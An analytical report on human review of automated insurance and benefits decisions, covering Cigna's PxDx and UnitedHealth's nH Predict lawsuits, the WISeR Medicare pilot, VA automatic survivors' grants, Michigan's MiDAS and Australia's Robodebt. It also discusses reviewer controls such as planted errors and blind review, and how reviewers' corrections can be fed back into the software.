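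At the end of March 2025, Judge Dale Drozd ruled on Cigna's request to dismiss the case. According to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025), he found that none of the six patients had alleged enough to support a claim for unpaid benefits, but allowed them to amend it. He also accepted Cigna's argument that three of them had no standing to complain about PxDx, as InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* reports. The other three could pursue their remaining claims. The ruling did not decide whether Cigna had done anything wrong.

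Hoff (2026), in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*, reports that by October 2026 the plaintiffs were asking the court to let them represent 3 million Cigna members. Both sides proposed in their *Joint Stipulation* (2026) that Cigna respond in January 2027. A separate class action over PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

Deciding claims in batches is not always careless. If a policy never covers a certain test for a certain diagnosis, reading 500 files individually will give the same answer for most of them. The exceptions are files where the clinic entered the wrong diagnosis code or the patient has a second condition that justifies the test. An insurer could measure how often these occur by reviewing a random sample of files from each batch. That rate would be better evidence of harm to patients than the 1.2-second figure. It would not address the plaintiffs' other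 complaint, that Cigna's policies promised a medical director's decision and patients did not get one.

### nH Predict and the projected length of stay

nH Predict is a tool from UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth that estimates, among other things, how long a patient will need to stay in a nursing facility after leaving hospital. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, an account by a critic of the industry, describes the lawsuit over it. Gene Lokken, who was 91, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

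The complaint alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appealed these denials and that about 90% of the appealed denials were reversed. Like the Medicare Advantage appeal figures, the 90% figure covers only denials that patients challenged, though people often quote it as an error rate for all denials.

The allegation about staff targets is more relevant to managing reviewers. According to the same account, internal documents show that naviHealth set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the days the tool projected, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. On a 17-day projection, 1% is about four hours. If the target applied to each patient, it left almost no room for judgement. If it applied to the average across a caseload, a coordinator could allow some longer stays as long as others were shorter.

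UnitedHealth Group describes the work differently in *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026). It says that about 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, may approve care but never deny it. They use the tool to plan a patient's discharge and to help set dates for reviewing the case. They refer doubtful cases to one of about 122 physicians, who decide each case individually and, the company says, without relying on the tool.

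Both accounts could be partly true. Coordinators under pressure to match the tool's projected days would tend to refer patients to a physician around the projected date. The target would then affect which patients faced a possible denial, and when, even if every physician judged independently.

In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the claims against UnitedHealth because the Medicare Act overrides them. He let the contract claims proceed. Those depend on whether the company kept its written promise that "clinical services staff" and physicians would make the decisions. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) required UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how it evaluates, pays and disciplines the coordinators and physicians who make recommendations on this kind of care. The company must also produce records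 of how its internal AI board oversaw the tool, but not the source code.

The order cites a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-hospital care had more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. Because UnitedHealth began using both at the same time, the increase can't be attributed to nH Predict alone. The court did not decide whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions. In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed in September, UnitedHealth Group again denied the central allegations and noted that the court had not certified a class.

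### What each control can show

Managers have several ways to find out whether reviewers are really reviewing, or to make it more likely that they will.

| Control | What it can show or do | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Time log | Shows approvals too fast for anyone to have read the file | Whether a slow reviewer was reading |
| Document-opening log | Shows which documents the reviewer never saw | Whether she understood the ones she opened |
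| Cap on volume | Leaves time for a proper review | How the reviewer uses the time |
| Planted errors | Measure the share of known errors a reviewer catches | Errors that nobody thought to plant |
| Blind second review | Shows how often two people working separately disagree | Which of them is right |
| Override rate by reviewer | Picks out someone who agrees with everything | Whether the overrides were correct |
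| Pay unrelated to denials or speed | Removes one reason to hurry or refuse | Pressure from managers and backlogs |

Time logs can overstate how long a reviewer spent on each claim. VA's logs appear to run from an officer's first action on a claim to its authorisation, so the minutes overlap if two claims are open at once. The Philadelphia office's director used this to explain why one officer had authorised six claims close together in a 78-minute period one morning. She said the officer spent 30 minutes on two claims, authorised both and moved on to the next pair. But the inspectors found that the officer had completed actions on 27 claims in that period.

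The document log was the strongest evidence in the case, and it covered all 15,600 decisions without anyone having to re-decide them. Claims software could also block approval until the reviewer has opened the documents needed to decide the claim. Some staff would then open the documents without reading them, so the log would become less informative over time.

From about October 2023, the manager of the Philadelphia office limited the officer to between eight and ten authorisations an hour, or roughly six to seven and a half minutes each. The officer did not always keep to the limit, and it did not make the officer open the right documents. The manager thought the cap had worked because the district office asked fewer questions afterwards.

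To plant an error, a manager takes a closed claim with a well-established answer, changes the software's recommendation to a wrong one, and puts the claim in the reviewer's queue among live claims. The system removes it before any payment or letter goes out. Airport security tests screeners in a similar way, by adding images of weapons to scans of ordinary bags. If a reviewer catches 12 of 20 planted errors, her observed catch rate is 60%, but her true rate could be anywhere from about 36% to 81%. If she catches 36 of 60, the range narrows to roughly 47% to 72%. The manager should also plant closed claims with correct recommendations, to measure how often the reviewer changes a right answer to a wrong one. Reviewers should know that some claims are planted, but not which ones.

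In a blind second review, another person decides the claim without seeing the first decision or the software's answer. Suppose the question is whether to pay, and two reviewers are each wrong 10% of the time for unrelated reasons. They will disagree on 18% of claims, and a third person must settle those. They will both be wrong on another 1%, and nobody will notice. These reviews can find errors that a manager would not think to plant, but each costs as much as a full review.

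Override rates are the easiest figures to collect, but they are easy to misread because they don't show whether the overrides were correct. Suppose the software gets 50 of 1,000 claims wrong. The reviewer described earlier, who catches 60% of errors and wrongly changes 1% of correct decisions, would override about 40 claims and leave about 30 wrong. A colleague who overrides 40 claims at random has the same override rate, but will on average correct two errors and wrongly change 38 good decisions, leaving 86 claims wrong. A rate near zero over hundreds of similar claims is still a good reason to check a reviewer's work.

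### The case for output targets

Employers have good reasons to count the claims each reviewer completes. A veteran whose valid claim waits for months goes without the money, and VA holds that higher productivity means better service. Health insurers must also meet legal deadlines. If nobody measures output, careful reviewers may end up doing the work of idle ones.

A quick review can also be the better use of limited time. In the earlier example, 1,400 proposed refusals reach reviewers each month and 450 are wrong. With 117 hours available, reviewers can check 350 claims at 20 minutes each. Those claims contain about 113 errors, so reviewers who catch 60% will correct about 68. At five minutes each, they can check all 1,400 claims and will correct 90 errors if they catch only 20%. The quick review is better as long as it catches more than 15% of errors and overturns few correct decisions.

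The argument therefore depends on how much accuracy drops as reviewers speed up, and claims organisations do not seem to have published figures on this. An insurer could measure this by assigning reviewers at random to different paces for a month and comparing how many planted errors they catch. A review in which nobody opens the application, as in Philadelphia, probably catches too few errors to justify even five minutes of a reviewer's time.

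Mello and colleagues say that insurers' claims staff often work under extreme time pressure, and want insurers that use AI to monitor more than decision speed and denial rates. Managers could set output targets that allow more time for harder claims, and ignore output above the target unless the reviewer remains accurate on blind reviews.

Paying reviewers per claim is riskier than setting a minimum pace because it rewards agreement with the software. If accepting a recommendation takes five minutes, and overriding it takes 25 because the reviewer must write a full account, each override costs her the pay for four more claims. Paying reviewers for denials more obviously encourages denials, and the fees paid to WISeR vendors give those firms a similar incentive. A flat salary avoids both incentives for reviewers. An insurer that wants to pay bonuses could base them on reviewers' performance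 on planted errors and blind reviews, giving wrongful denials at least as much weight as wrongful payments.

Changing reviewers' pay may not be enough. The inspectors describe output targets for the managers in Philadelphia, but do not report that the officer earned anything extra per claim. An insurer that pays its reviewers a flat salary could still have the same problem if it judges their supervisors on the number of claims closed.

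## Results of human review in deployed claims programmes

VA's Philadelphia office and its blood pressure sheets are examples of human review failing in particular parts of one agency. Whole programmes can also be compared, because some require a clinician's review before every refusal and others have let software decide alone. The comparison is rough because these programmes dealt with different claims, and hardly any agency has decided the same kind of claim with and without a reviewer. Differences in results could therefore usually have causes other than the reviewer.

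| Programme | Where a person came in | Main trouble |
|---|---|---|
| WISeR, US Medicare, since 2026 | A clinician reviews every refusal | Long delays, and refusal rates that differ widely between states |
| Survivors' benefits, VA, since 2020 | Nobody reviews an automatic grant | Letters that omit required facts, and some wrong payments |
| Unemployment fraud, Michigan, 2013–2015 | Nobody in about 40,000 cases, staff in about 22,600 | Most findings of fraud were wrong |
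| Robodebt, Australia, 2015–2019 | Staff were responsible on paper | An unlawful way of calculating debts |
| Housing benefit checks, UK, 2020–2023 | Staff investigated every flagged claim | About two in three flagged claims were correct |

### A clinician behind every refusal

WISeR is a pilot in which technology companies review requests for certain procedures in traditional Medicare. It is a form of approve-only automation, with a clinician reviewing every refusal. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, describes the process in its *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*. A doctor sends the patient's records to the company responsible for her state, whose software helps to compare them with Medicare's existing coverage rules. If the request is refused, the doctor can resubmit it as often as she likes and ask to discuss it with a clinician. She can also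 skip the request, but her claim then goes through a medical review before Medicare pays it.

The most useful figures on the effect of clinicians' review come from Texas. According to Medicare Policy Initiative's *CMS's WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* (2026), which cites The Washington Post, about 62% of requests there were approved at first, and approvals rose to 84% of all requests after physicians had reviewed the rest. Out of every 100 requests, physicians therefore reviewed about 38, approved 22 of them (58%) and refused 16.

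The second figure, 84%, seems to be the share of all requests approved, including those approved after human review. EFF, a digital rights group, sued CMS for records of the pilot, and its *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violation of the Freedom of Information Act* (2026) describes 84% of requests as approved "once a human reviews them". That could also mean that physicians approve 84% of the requests they see. But then about 94% of all requests would be approved, which would not fit the complaint's unfavourable comparison of Texas with Medicare Advantage, where the rate is just over 92%.

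If the company had refused every request its software could not approve, it would have refused 22 more in every 100. The physicians deserve credit for those approvals, but they did not necessarily correct 22 mistakes, because the software had not refused these requests and some probably lacked a document that the doctor's office later supplied. The figures cover only the early months in one state, and they do not show whether the 16 refusals were right or how many of the 62 quick approvals Medicare should have refused.

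Comparing Texas with Medicare Advantage is not quite fair either, because CMS chose the WISeR procedures on suspicion of overuse, whereas Medicare Advantage plans require approval for a much wider range of care. PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States* reports that Abe Sutton, who directs the CMS centre in charge of the pilot, expected the rates to differ, particularly at first. The Texas vendor, Cohere Health, expects approvals to rise as doctors learn which documents to send.

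Oklahoma's vendor, Humata Health, appears to have given two versions of one figure. Its chief executive told Think Global Health's *AI-Driven Pilot Program Delays Access to Care for Americans* that 88% of requests are approved immediately and that a physician and a nurse review the other 12%. In CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays* (2026), the 88% applies only to cases in which the clinical data support approval. In Texas, 84% of requests were eventually approved. If the same share of Oklahoma's requests deserved approval, the second version would mean that about 74% of all requests were approved immediately and clinicians reviewed the other 26%, about twice the share in the first version.

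Refusals were far more common in Washington state than in Texas. Records that EFF obtained through its lawsuit show that two vendors refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months (EFF, 2026). One of them, Washington's vendor Virtix Health, refused more requests than it approved. Texas had the same rule about clinicians, and about one request in six there ended in refusal. The two states may differ in the mix of procedures, in how well doctors document them, and in whether repeated refusals of the same request are counted. Even so, the gap is large enough to suggest that requiring a clinician does little to determine how strict a programme will be.

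### Mistakes and delays that the clinicians did not prevent

Some refusals seem to contain errors that a clinician who read the file would have caught. James Webb, a radiologist in Tulsa, told CBS News that he had recorded four times that a patient had no numbness. The refusal cited numbness, which in the reviewer's view ruled out the operation. An Arizona doctor described a refusal about the middle of the back for a patient who needed an injection in the neck. Staff at another Oklahoma practice said reviewers had asked for scans that were already in the file.

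The doctors suspect that the software invented or garbled these details. Humata's chief executive says he has heard of no such errors, and a hurried person can also misread "no numbness" as "numbness". Whether the software or a person made the mistake, the clinician's review did not stop it. A few complaints cannot show how often this happens, particularly since doctors have no reason to report refusals they consider fair.

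It is unclear who makes the final decision. CMS says clinicians working with the vendors do, but a software engineer at one of the vendors, who asked Think Global Health not to name him, claimed that CMS employees do. He also claimed that the AI differs little from the text-analysis software insurers have used for decades. If he is right about who decides even some of the requests, the quality of the vendors' clinicians matters less than critics and CMS assume.

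Delay has been a more widespread problem. Vendors are supposed to answer an ordinary request within 72 hours, but the released records include one that went unanswered for 83 days. In Washington, procedures that used to take about two weeks from request to completion often took four to eight weeks, according to hospital data in RISE's *Another report finds WISeR pilot causing longer delays, higher costs, and care denials*. The University of Washington's medical system waited 15 to 20 days on average for an answer, whether or not the request was urgent. CMS ordered Virtix to submit a plan for correcting its turnaround times, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *CMS Slaps Its Own A.I. Contractor in Controversial WISeR Program*. The company acknowledged procedural problems but described them as a natural part of a pilot, as quoted in OPB's *Washington seniors face denied, delayed care under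 AI Medicare review program* (2026).

Software and administrative problems added to the delays that clinicians caused. In Arizona, the tracking number that a doctor needs to get paid often arrived days after the approval itself, so Medicare refused to pay for procedures that the vendor had approved. Ohio doctors said the website of their vendor, Innovaccer, did not work fully for weeks. A month before the launch, Innovaccer had warned CMS that its software was unfinished and that it would approve every request automatically until the software was ready. If it did so, human review could not have affected patients in Ohio during that period, yet in March doctors there were still complaining that patients in pain had waited weeks for an answer.

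Any account of the burdens of human review should include these delays. The $40 cost of a review in the earlier examples covered only the reviewer's time. Waiting three weeks for a spinal injection also burdens the patient, whether or not the vendor eventually approves the request.

### Paying the reviewer's employer from the savings

Vendors can receive up to 20% of the money that Medicare saves on refused requests, according to EFF's complaint. CMS adjusts the payment by a quality score, which reflects how quickly and accurately a vendor decides. CMS presents this adjustment as a safeguard against improper refusals, but under the rules that EFF obtained, a low score reduces payment by only 5 to 10%.

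Suppose a refused procedure would have cost Medicare $5,000, and the vendor earns $1,000 for each refusal. A vendor that correctly refuses 1,000 requests earns $1 million. If it also wrongly refuses 200 and loses 10% of its total earnings as a penalty, it earns $1.08 million. If patients and doctors appealed the wrongful refusals as often and as successfully as people in Medicare Advantage did in 2023, about 19 would be reversed, and the vendor would still earn about $1.06 million.

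CMS responds that the pilot discourages wrongful refusals in other ways besides taking back a vendor's payment after a successful appeal. A vendor pays to review every resubmission but can be paid only once per patient. CMS also audits decisions and can expel a vendor with a high error rate. It says the pilot does not change what Medicare covers and excludes emergency care and anything that would pose a substantial risk if delayed. According to CBS News, the health department's inspector general found that Medicare spending on skin substitutes, one of the products in the pilot, had risen by nearly 700% in two years.

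Resubmission is probably the strongest of these safeguards. If a doctor sends a better file three days later, the vendor must pay a clinician to review the request again, and if the vendor then approves it, there is no saving to share. This works only if doctors' offices have staff to resubmit and patients can wait. Expulsion would be a much larger threat than a 10% cut, although CMS has so far asked vendors to explain or correct their problems. Nobody has shown that any vendor refused requests in order to earn more, and the records so far do not cover how vendors pay individual clinicians.

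An attempt to repeal the pilot failed in the Senate in the summer of 2026, and the pilot is due to run until the end of 2031. A CMS planning document from June 2025 lists cancer treatment, MRI scans and air ambulances among the services that might be added. A 15-day wait for an answer would do far more harm with these services than it does with most of the procedures now in the pilot.

### Fewer procedures, but which ones?

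Hannah Neprash of the University of Minnesota and Michael Barnett of Brown University published the first controlled estimate of WISeR's effect in JAMA in October 2026. They used a dataset of more than 310 million patient records to compare the change in the number of targeted procedures in the six pilot states with the change everywhere else, between the two years before the launch and the six months after it (HealthDay, 2026). This comparison should largely cancel out the effects of nationwide changes, such as a new price for skin substitutes.

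Epidural steroid injections fell 15.0% from their earlier level, or about 110 a month, and the other targeted services fell 19.5%, or about 56 a month. TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* adds that services outside the pilot did not change significantly, which makes it more likely that prior authorization caused the drop.

The drop has several possible sources, and clinicians control only one of them, the refusal of a procedure. Some requests may still have been in a queue in June, in which case some of the missing procedures will have come later. Doctors may not have made some requests because they knew the patient did not qualify or because the paperwork was not worth the trouble. Some patients may have gone to another state. One Oklahoma cattle farmer told CBS News that he was considering Kansas. Each such trip would lower the count in a pilot state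 and raise it in the comparison group.

If the monthly figures are averages for each state, the pilot states had about 6,000 fewer targeted procedures in the data over the six months. Two vendors alone had refused more than three times that many requests by the end of March. Some of the difference arises because the dataset doesn't cover every hospital and clinic. The rest is presumably repeated refusals of the same request and refusals that later became approvals.

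Neprash said that the researchers could not yet tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. Medicare's savings would be the same either way. To find out, someone would have to read the records of patients who did not get the procedure, or follow those patients to see whether they ended up in hospital, on opioids or no worse off. A fall of 15 to 20% is evidence that the programme reduced spending on these procedures, but it does not show how accurate the clinicians were.

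### Survivors' claims that no person sees

VA says a trained employee decides every disability claim, but it grants some benefits for veterans' survivors with no employee involved. These are monthly payments, usually to a widow or widower, for a death that resulted from military service. VA OIG's *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans' Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026) examined the system that grants them. The system reads scanned documents such as the death certificate and the application, applies fixed rules, and generates the decision, the payment and the letter. It cannot refuse a benefit, and any claim that fails a rule goes to staff.

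The inspectors reviewed a sample of 160 from an estimated 8,100 automatic grants made between September 2023 and August 2024. The evidence supported the grant in most cases, but all 160 had a legal or procedural fault in the decision or the letter. The inspectors estimated that at least 8,000 of the year's grants had such a fault. Most decisions listed the death certificate as the only evidence, even when the system had relied on other documents. In 145 cases the letter did not state the findings in the survivor's favour, which suggests at least 7,000 such letters in the year.

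Findings in a claimant's favour matter even to someone who has won. Such a finding might be that the veteran had qualifying service or that the claimant was a valid surviving spouse. These findings bind later VA decision-makers unless there is a clear error, so a widow whose payment is questioned years later could point to them. Faults such as listing conditions in the wrong order on an internal sheet matter much less to the claimant.

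Nine of the 160 decisions led to wrong payments. Such errors occurred when the system granted a benefit for a death unrelated to service, failed to check who was eligible, used the wrong start date, or left out extra money for a caregiver. The inspectors' central estimate is 418 wrong payments in the year, or about 5% of the grants, worth $6.7 million. Their headline figure of "at least 2 percent" is the cautious estimate, about 190 payments worth $2.7 million. Both dollar totals combine underpayments and overpayments.

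On the central estimate, an error costs about $16,000 and the chance of one is 5.1%. If a review costs $40 and reviewers catch 60% of errors and spoil 1% of correct decisions, the cost rule favours review when the chance of an error is above about 2%, so a person should look at each grant. If reviewers catch only 20% of errors, the threshold rises to about 6% and review costs more than it saves. Some of these payments will continue for years, which strengthens the case for review by raising the loss from an error, but a missing-eligibility rule would be cheaper to correct once in the software than 400 times by hand.

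The faults in the letters were almost uniform, as expected from fixed rules. A VA analyst had reported in April 2020 that the automatic decisions listed only the death certificate as evidence. VA closed the report the same month without changing the system because it judged that the letter and the decision together mentioned enough evidence. The inspectors found similar errors in 20 more decisions from autumn 2025. Staff writing the letters by hand would have left out different things on different days, and a colleague might have noticed.

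Even so, the review cannot show whether staff would have done better, because the inspectors sampled no decisions by staff. VA told them that its staff often used the short form of explanation too, although the manual then required a long one. VA's quality checks did little to compensate, because the checklist for automatic decisions mainly covered whether the software had read the data correctly and whether the grant was right, and left out most of the content of the letter. The separate checklist for decisions by staff did cover the legal requirements.

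VA rejected part of the criticism. It argued that the automatic decisions comply with the law, which sets no minimum number of favourable findings and does not say whether they belong in the decision or the letter. It also argued that the two checklists should never be identical, because the one for staff is meant to catch variation between people, which software does not have. VA questioned the inspectors' approach to deaths from high blood pressure, which they had sampled more heavily after early tests suggested more errors there. The inspectors replied that they had drawn no conclusion about that group, that they had weighted the results, and that VA had not raised this objection during the review.

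The argument about checklists is partly right. If the software always or never prints a phrase, checking one letter is enough, rather than 160, as long as somebody reads the whole letter. VA's objection to the legal finding is harder to accept, because its own staff agreed in May 2025 that the letters lacked proper notice of favourable findings. VA has since promised changes to the letters on a new system, with a target of October 2026, and removed the requirement for long explanations from its manual in the month the inspectors first reported their findings.

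In the PACT Act of 2022, which expanded benefits for veterans exposed to toxic substances, Congress required VA to describe how its modernisation would incorporate certain principles, including that automation "should not be end-to-end" and that staff should still make the decisions to grant benefits. VA's lawyers considered these principles aspirational because the act uses the word "should", and advised that it did not prevent VA from paying some survivors automatically. VA did not tell Congress in its plan that it was making such payments. The inspectors did not say that automatic grants were unlawful. A widow who would otherwise wait months for her first payment might well prefer a fast grant, even with a poor letter.

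### Michigan and Robodebt

Mistakes do far more harm when software is used to accuse people of fraud. From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to look for fraud by comparing claimants' reports with employers' records. When the two did not match, the system sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account that she no longer checked. If she did not reply in time, the system could issue a finding of fraud against her. The agency then demanded repayment of the benefits plus a penalty of four times the amount, and took money from people's wages and tax refunds.

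The agency later reviewed its fraud findings. It had been wrong in 85% (about 34,000) of the 40,195 cases that the system decided with no person involved, and in 44% (about 10,000) of the 22,589 cases that had some human involvement.

The error rate was about half as high in cases with "some human involvement", but human review may not explain the whole difference. The agency had not assigned cases to staff at random, and staff may have received cases in which the claimant had replied, which gave them something to decide on. That involvement could also mean anything from an interview to a click. The 44% error rate in these cases is more informative than the apparent halving. An employee who opened a file containing an employer's record and an unanswered questionnaire had no more evidence than the software unless she telephoned the claimant. In 2022 the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle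 a lawsuit over the system.

Australia's Robodebt scheme went wrong earlier, in the calculation. It spread a person's annual income from tax records evenly over the year's 26 fortnights. If a student earned 1,200 Australian dollars a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefit for the other half, truthfully reporting no income, her annual income of $15,600 would average $600 a fortnight. The scheme would treat this as undeclared income in each fortnight on benefit, and demand part of her benefit back unless she could prove otherwise with old payslips. Staff could previously get those records from employers.

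A Federal Court judge found in 2021 that the Australian government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people through the Robodebt scheme and had collected about A$751 million of it. A royal commission in 2023 called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Staff who processed notices in a hurry, as the EDPS describes, made things worse. Careful staff would not have helped much if they had applied the same averaging rule correctly, because reviewers can protect people from a bad rule only if they are allowed to reject it.

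In 2017, members of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals in Australia began setting aside debts from the Robodebt scheme that were based only on averaged income. The government did not challenge these rulings in a higher court, where the result would have been public and binding. Human review therefore corrected the debts of people who appealed, but the government kept using the same unlawful calculation for other people until late 2019.

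### Programmes in which review seems to have helped

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions uses software to choose which benefit claims its staff should investigate. In 2024 The Guardian reported figures, obtained by the campaign group Big Brother Watch, on a system that flagged housing benefit claims as likely to be wrong. A pilot had led the department to expect errors in 64% of flagged claims, but over the next three years staff found errors in only 34 to 37%. About 200,000 people with correct claims therefore faced investigation.

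The staff did what reviewers are supposed to do, since these people did not lose their benefit because of a flag alone. In Michigan, the software had a much higher rate of false accusations, and these led directly to penalties. Still, the UK claimants had to find documents and answer questions, and the department paid staff to check two correct claims for every wrong one. That may be a reasonable rate, because a random sample would probably contain fewer errors.

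For a separate model, which looks for fraud in applications for advance payments, the department did compare the results with random selection, and reported that the model was about three times as good at finding risky claims. Its internal analysis also found that the model disproportionately selected some groups by age, disability, marital status and nationality. The department pointed out that a person always makes the final decision. This protects claimants from losing money because of their nationality, but they can still be investigated because of it.

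Allianz says its system for spoiled-food claims in Australia cut the time to process and settle a claim by about 80%. In one of the company's two accounts of the system, a person still makes the payment decision. The claims are small, the weather on the day is easy to verify, and a mistake costs little, so a very light review may suit them. The 80% figure does not measure how often the person changes the proposed payment. If that almost never happens, checking a random sample of settled claims would protect the company just as well as having a person approve every one.

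In 2024, Nevada's unemployment agency announced a system, built with Google, that reads the transcript of an appeal hearing and drafts the decision. A human referee must review the draft before the decision is issued. Officials expected the system to cut writing time from hours to minutes in some cases. Unlike most people who review software's decisions, the referee has heard the case and could form a view before seeing the draft. But a referee who finishes in minutes has little time to check the draft against the transcript. The state could test how well this review works by having other referees decide a sample of the same appeals without a draft.

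Independent figures on accuracy are scarce for all of these programmes. The UK housing benefit figures are the best because they count what staff found after investigating, but those staff work for the department itself. In the WISeR pilot, the 22 extra approvals per 100 requests in Texas benefit patients, compared with a programme that lets software refuse requests. None of these programmes has published a check of reviewers' payments and refusals against a trusted second opinion on randomly chosen claims.

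### Why successful appeals do not give the error rate

Critics of prior authorization often cite the results of appeals. In a June 2026 letter to CMS, Rep. Suzan DelBene's office (2026) cited a 2018 inspector general's report that 75% of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage were overturned, and a 2026 report that put the figure at 95% for the care patients need after leaving hospital. The office took the first figure to suggest that the initial denials were often unfounded. The newest yearly figure for Medicare Advantage as a whole, from an Undark article that POZ republished, is 81% for 2024, almost the same as the 81.7% for 2023.

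But the 2018 report also found that patients and doctors appealed only about 1% of denials, so the 75% amounts to seven or eight of every 1,000 denials.

In 2023, there were about 117 appeals and 96 reversals for every 1,000 denials. As explained earlier, these figures are consistent with any error rate from about 10% to 80%. The table shows what share of wrong denials and what share of correct ones people would have to appeal for each rate to be true, assuming appeals reviewers were always right.

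| Share of all denials that were wrong | Wrong denials | Share of them appealed | Correct denials | Share of them appealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 96% | 900 | 2.3% |
| 20% | 200 | 48% | 800 | 2.6% |
| 40% | 400 | 24% | 600 | 3.5% |
| 80% | 800 | 12% | 200 | 10.5% |

Each row gives 117 appeals and a success rate of 82%. The first row requires nearly every wrongly refused patient to appeal, which is hard to believe because many are ill and some never learn that they can. The last row requires people to appeal correct denials almost as often as wrong ones, which is also doubtful because a doctor can usually tell a weak case from a strong one. The middle rows are more plausible, but the appeals data fit 20% and 40% equally well.

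When a late document from the doctor leads to a reversal, the first reviewer may have decided correctly on the file she had, but she failed to ask for the missing page. Appeals reviewers can also be too lenient, and a plan may reverse denials it still thinks were correct because it would rather pay than argue.

According to AcademyHealth's *Prior Authorization Reform* (2026), Medicare Advantage plans made nearly 53 million prior authorization decisions in 2024 and refused up to 8% of them, or about four million. If people appealed at the 2023 rate, nobody took a second look at roughly three and a half million of those refusals.

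WISeR's appeals will be even less representative, because patients cannot appeal a refused request directly. Under CMS's rules, the doctor must first warn the patient that Medicare may not pay, then carry out the procedure and submit a claim, and only the refusal of that claim can be appealed. Patients who cannot risk the bill and clinics that will not work without payment will never reach that stage. Doctors are much more likely to resubmit the request or give up. A low number of appeals would therefore be weak evidence that the clinicians' refusals were right, and the rule that takes back a vendor's payment after a successful appeal will seldom apply.

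CMS already audits the vendors' decisions for their quality scores. Its auditors could draw refusals at random in each state, decide them again from the original records without seeing the vendor's answer, and publish the results. Patients and Congress would then learn how often the clinicians' refusals in Washington are wrong and whether those in Texas are wrong less often. A sample of 400 refusals per state would be enough to estimate each state's error rate to within about five percentage points.

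## Turning reviewers' corrections into a better system

An adjuster who overrides the software's refusal of the kitchen claim corrects one decision. The next homeowner with a split supply line and some old rot will get the same wrong refusal unless someone changes the software, and the next reviewer may not notice. To fix the software, an insurer has to record the correction, confirm it, find the cause of the error, choose a repair, test it, release it and monitor the results. VA designed its override process partly to improve its rating software, according to the VA Office of Inspector General. The software still does the first step by logging each override, but nobody has regularly reviewed the log since 2019.

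### Following one override

The record of the kitchen override should include the software's output ("gradual leak, refuse"), the pages it read, and the versions of the model, instructions and policy text it used. It should also include the adjuster's decision, her written reason and a reason code from a short list, such as "overlooked a fact in the file". Someone can then count similar cases by code and check them by reading the written reasons. In VA's software, reviewers are asked for only a code for some kinds of override and only free text for others.

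Some of this information is best recorded immediately. In *Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), 40 customer support staff at Airbnb corrected a language model's suggested replies during their normal work. When staff noted missing information while still dealing with the customer, their notes scored 76.5% for agreement with later checks, compared with 63.9% when they did it afterwards. Timing made little difference to their other judgements. An adjuster could therefore record immediately which fact or document the software lacked and fill in the rest later.

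A second reader then opens the invoice and decides the point independently. If she agrees with the adjuster, an analyst looks for the cause of the error. He checks whether the invoice was in the file, whether the software's copy of it contained the words about the split line, and whether the policy wording was the right one. If all three were in order, he might then notice that the prompt calls for "the cause of the loss", and that the model gave one cause when there were two. He rewrites the prompt to call for every cause, with the page that supports it, and runs the claim again, and the model reports both causes.

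Other causes need other repairs.

| Cause | Example | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong rule | The software subtracts the deductible twice | Correct the code and reopen the past claims it affected |
| Outdated policy text | The software applies last year's hail wording | Replace the text and store the dates on which each version applies |
| Missing document | The therapy notes on page 31 never reached the model | Repair the scanning or the search |
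| Bad prompt | The model names one of two causes | Reword the prompt |
| Wrong threshold | Claims scored 96% are right only 90% of the time | Rescale the scores or raise the threshold |
| Model lacks the skill | It calls nearly every leak sudden, even with all the documents and a clear prompt | Retrain or replace the model, or give that step to a person |
| Reviewer's mistake | A rater overrides a valid warning | Leave the software alone and tell the rater |

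Retraining the model should usually come last. Shu, Dan and colleagues (2026), in their paper on ESCROW, a system built at the Canadian bank BMO, point out that a retrained model is hard to audit or roll back. A changed instruction is only a few sentences, which a compliance officer can read and approve.

The number of corrections needed before a repair also depends on the cause of the error. A faulty rule makes the same mistake on every matching claim, so one confirmed correction is enough. A language model may fail on a file once and succeed the next time, so the analyst should run the file several times before deciding the failure is a pattern.

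The process can fail even when the first report is right, as it did when VA closed the 2020 report about its automatic survivors' decisions without changing the system. According to VA OIG, VA could have reconsidered during the reviews it does after system updates or when it notices a trend, but neither kind of review led to a recommendation for improving the automation in the year the inspectors examined.

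### Why raw corrections mislead

Suppose an insurer receives 10,000 claims in a month. The software decides 9,000 by itself and sends 1,000 to reviewers, who override it on 150. The insurer can't safely assume that the software was wrong on those 150 claims or that it was right on the other 9,850, so it shouldn't train the next version on that basis.

Some overrides are mistakes. VA's raters overrode the re-examination warning roughly 660 times, and about 480 of those overrides were unwarranted. Software that learned from them would have learned to drop a warning that was right in nearly three-quarters of those cases. VA's dashboard also counts overrides that raters reversed before they finished the decision, so some of the corrections it counts never took effect.

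Many acceptances are mistakes too, because reviewers who defer to the software confirm its errors. Suppose, as in the earlier examples, that these reviewers catch 60% of errors and wrongly change 1% of correct decisions. The 150 overrides would then imply about 237 errors, of which reviewers corrected 142 and missed 95. The other eight overrides would be wrong changes to correct decisions. The record would list the 95 missed errors, 11% of the 850 acceptances, as decisions that a person confirmed.

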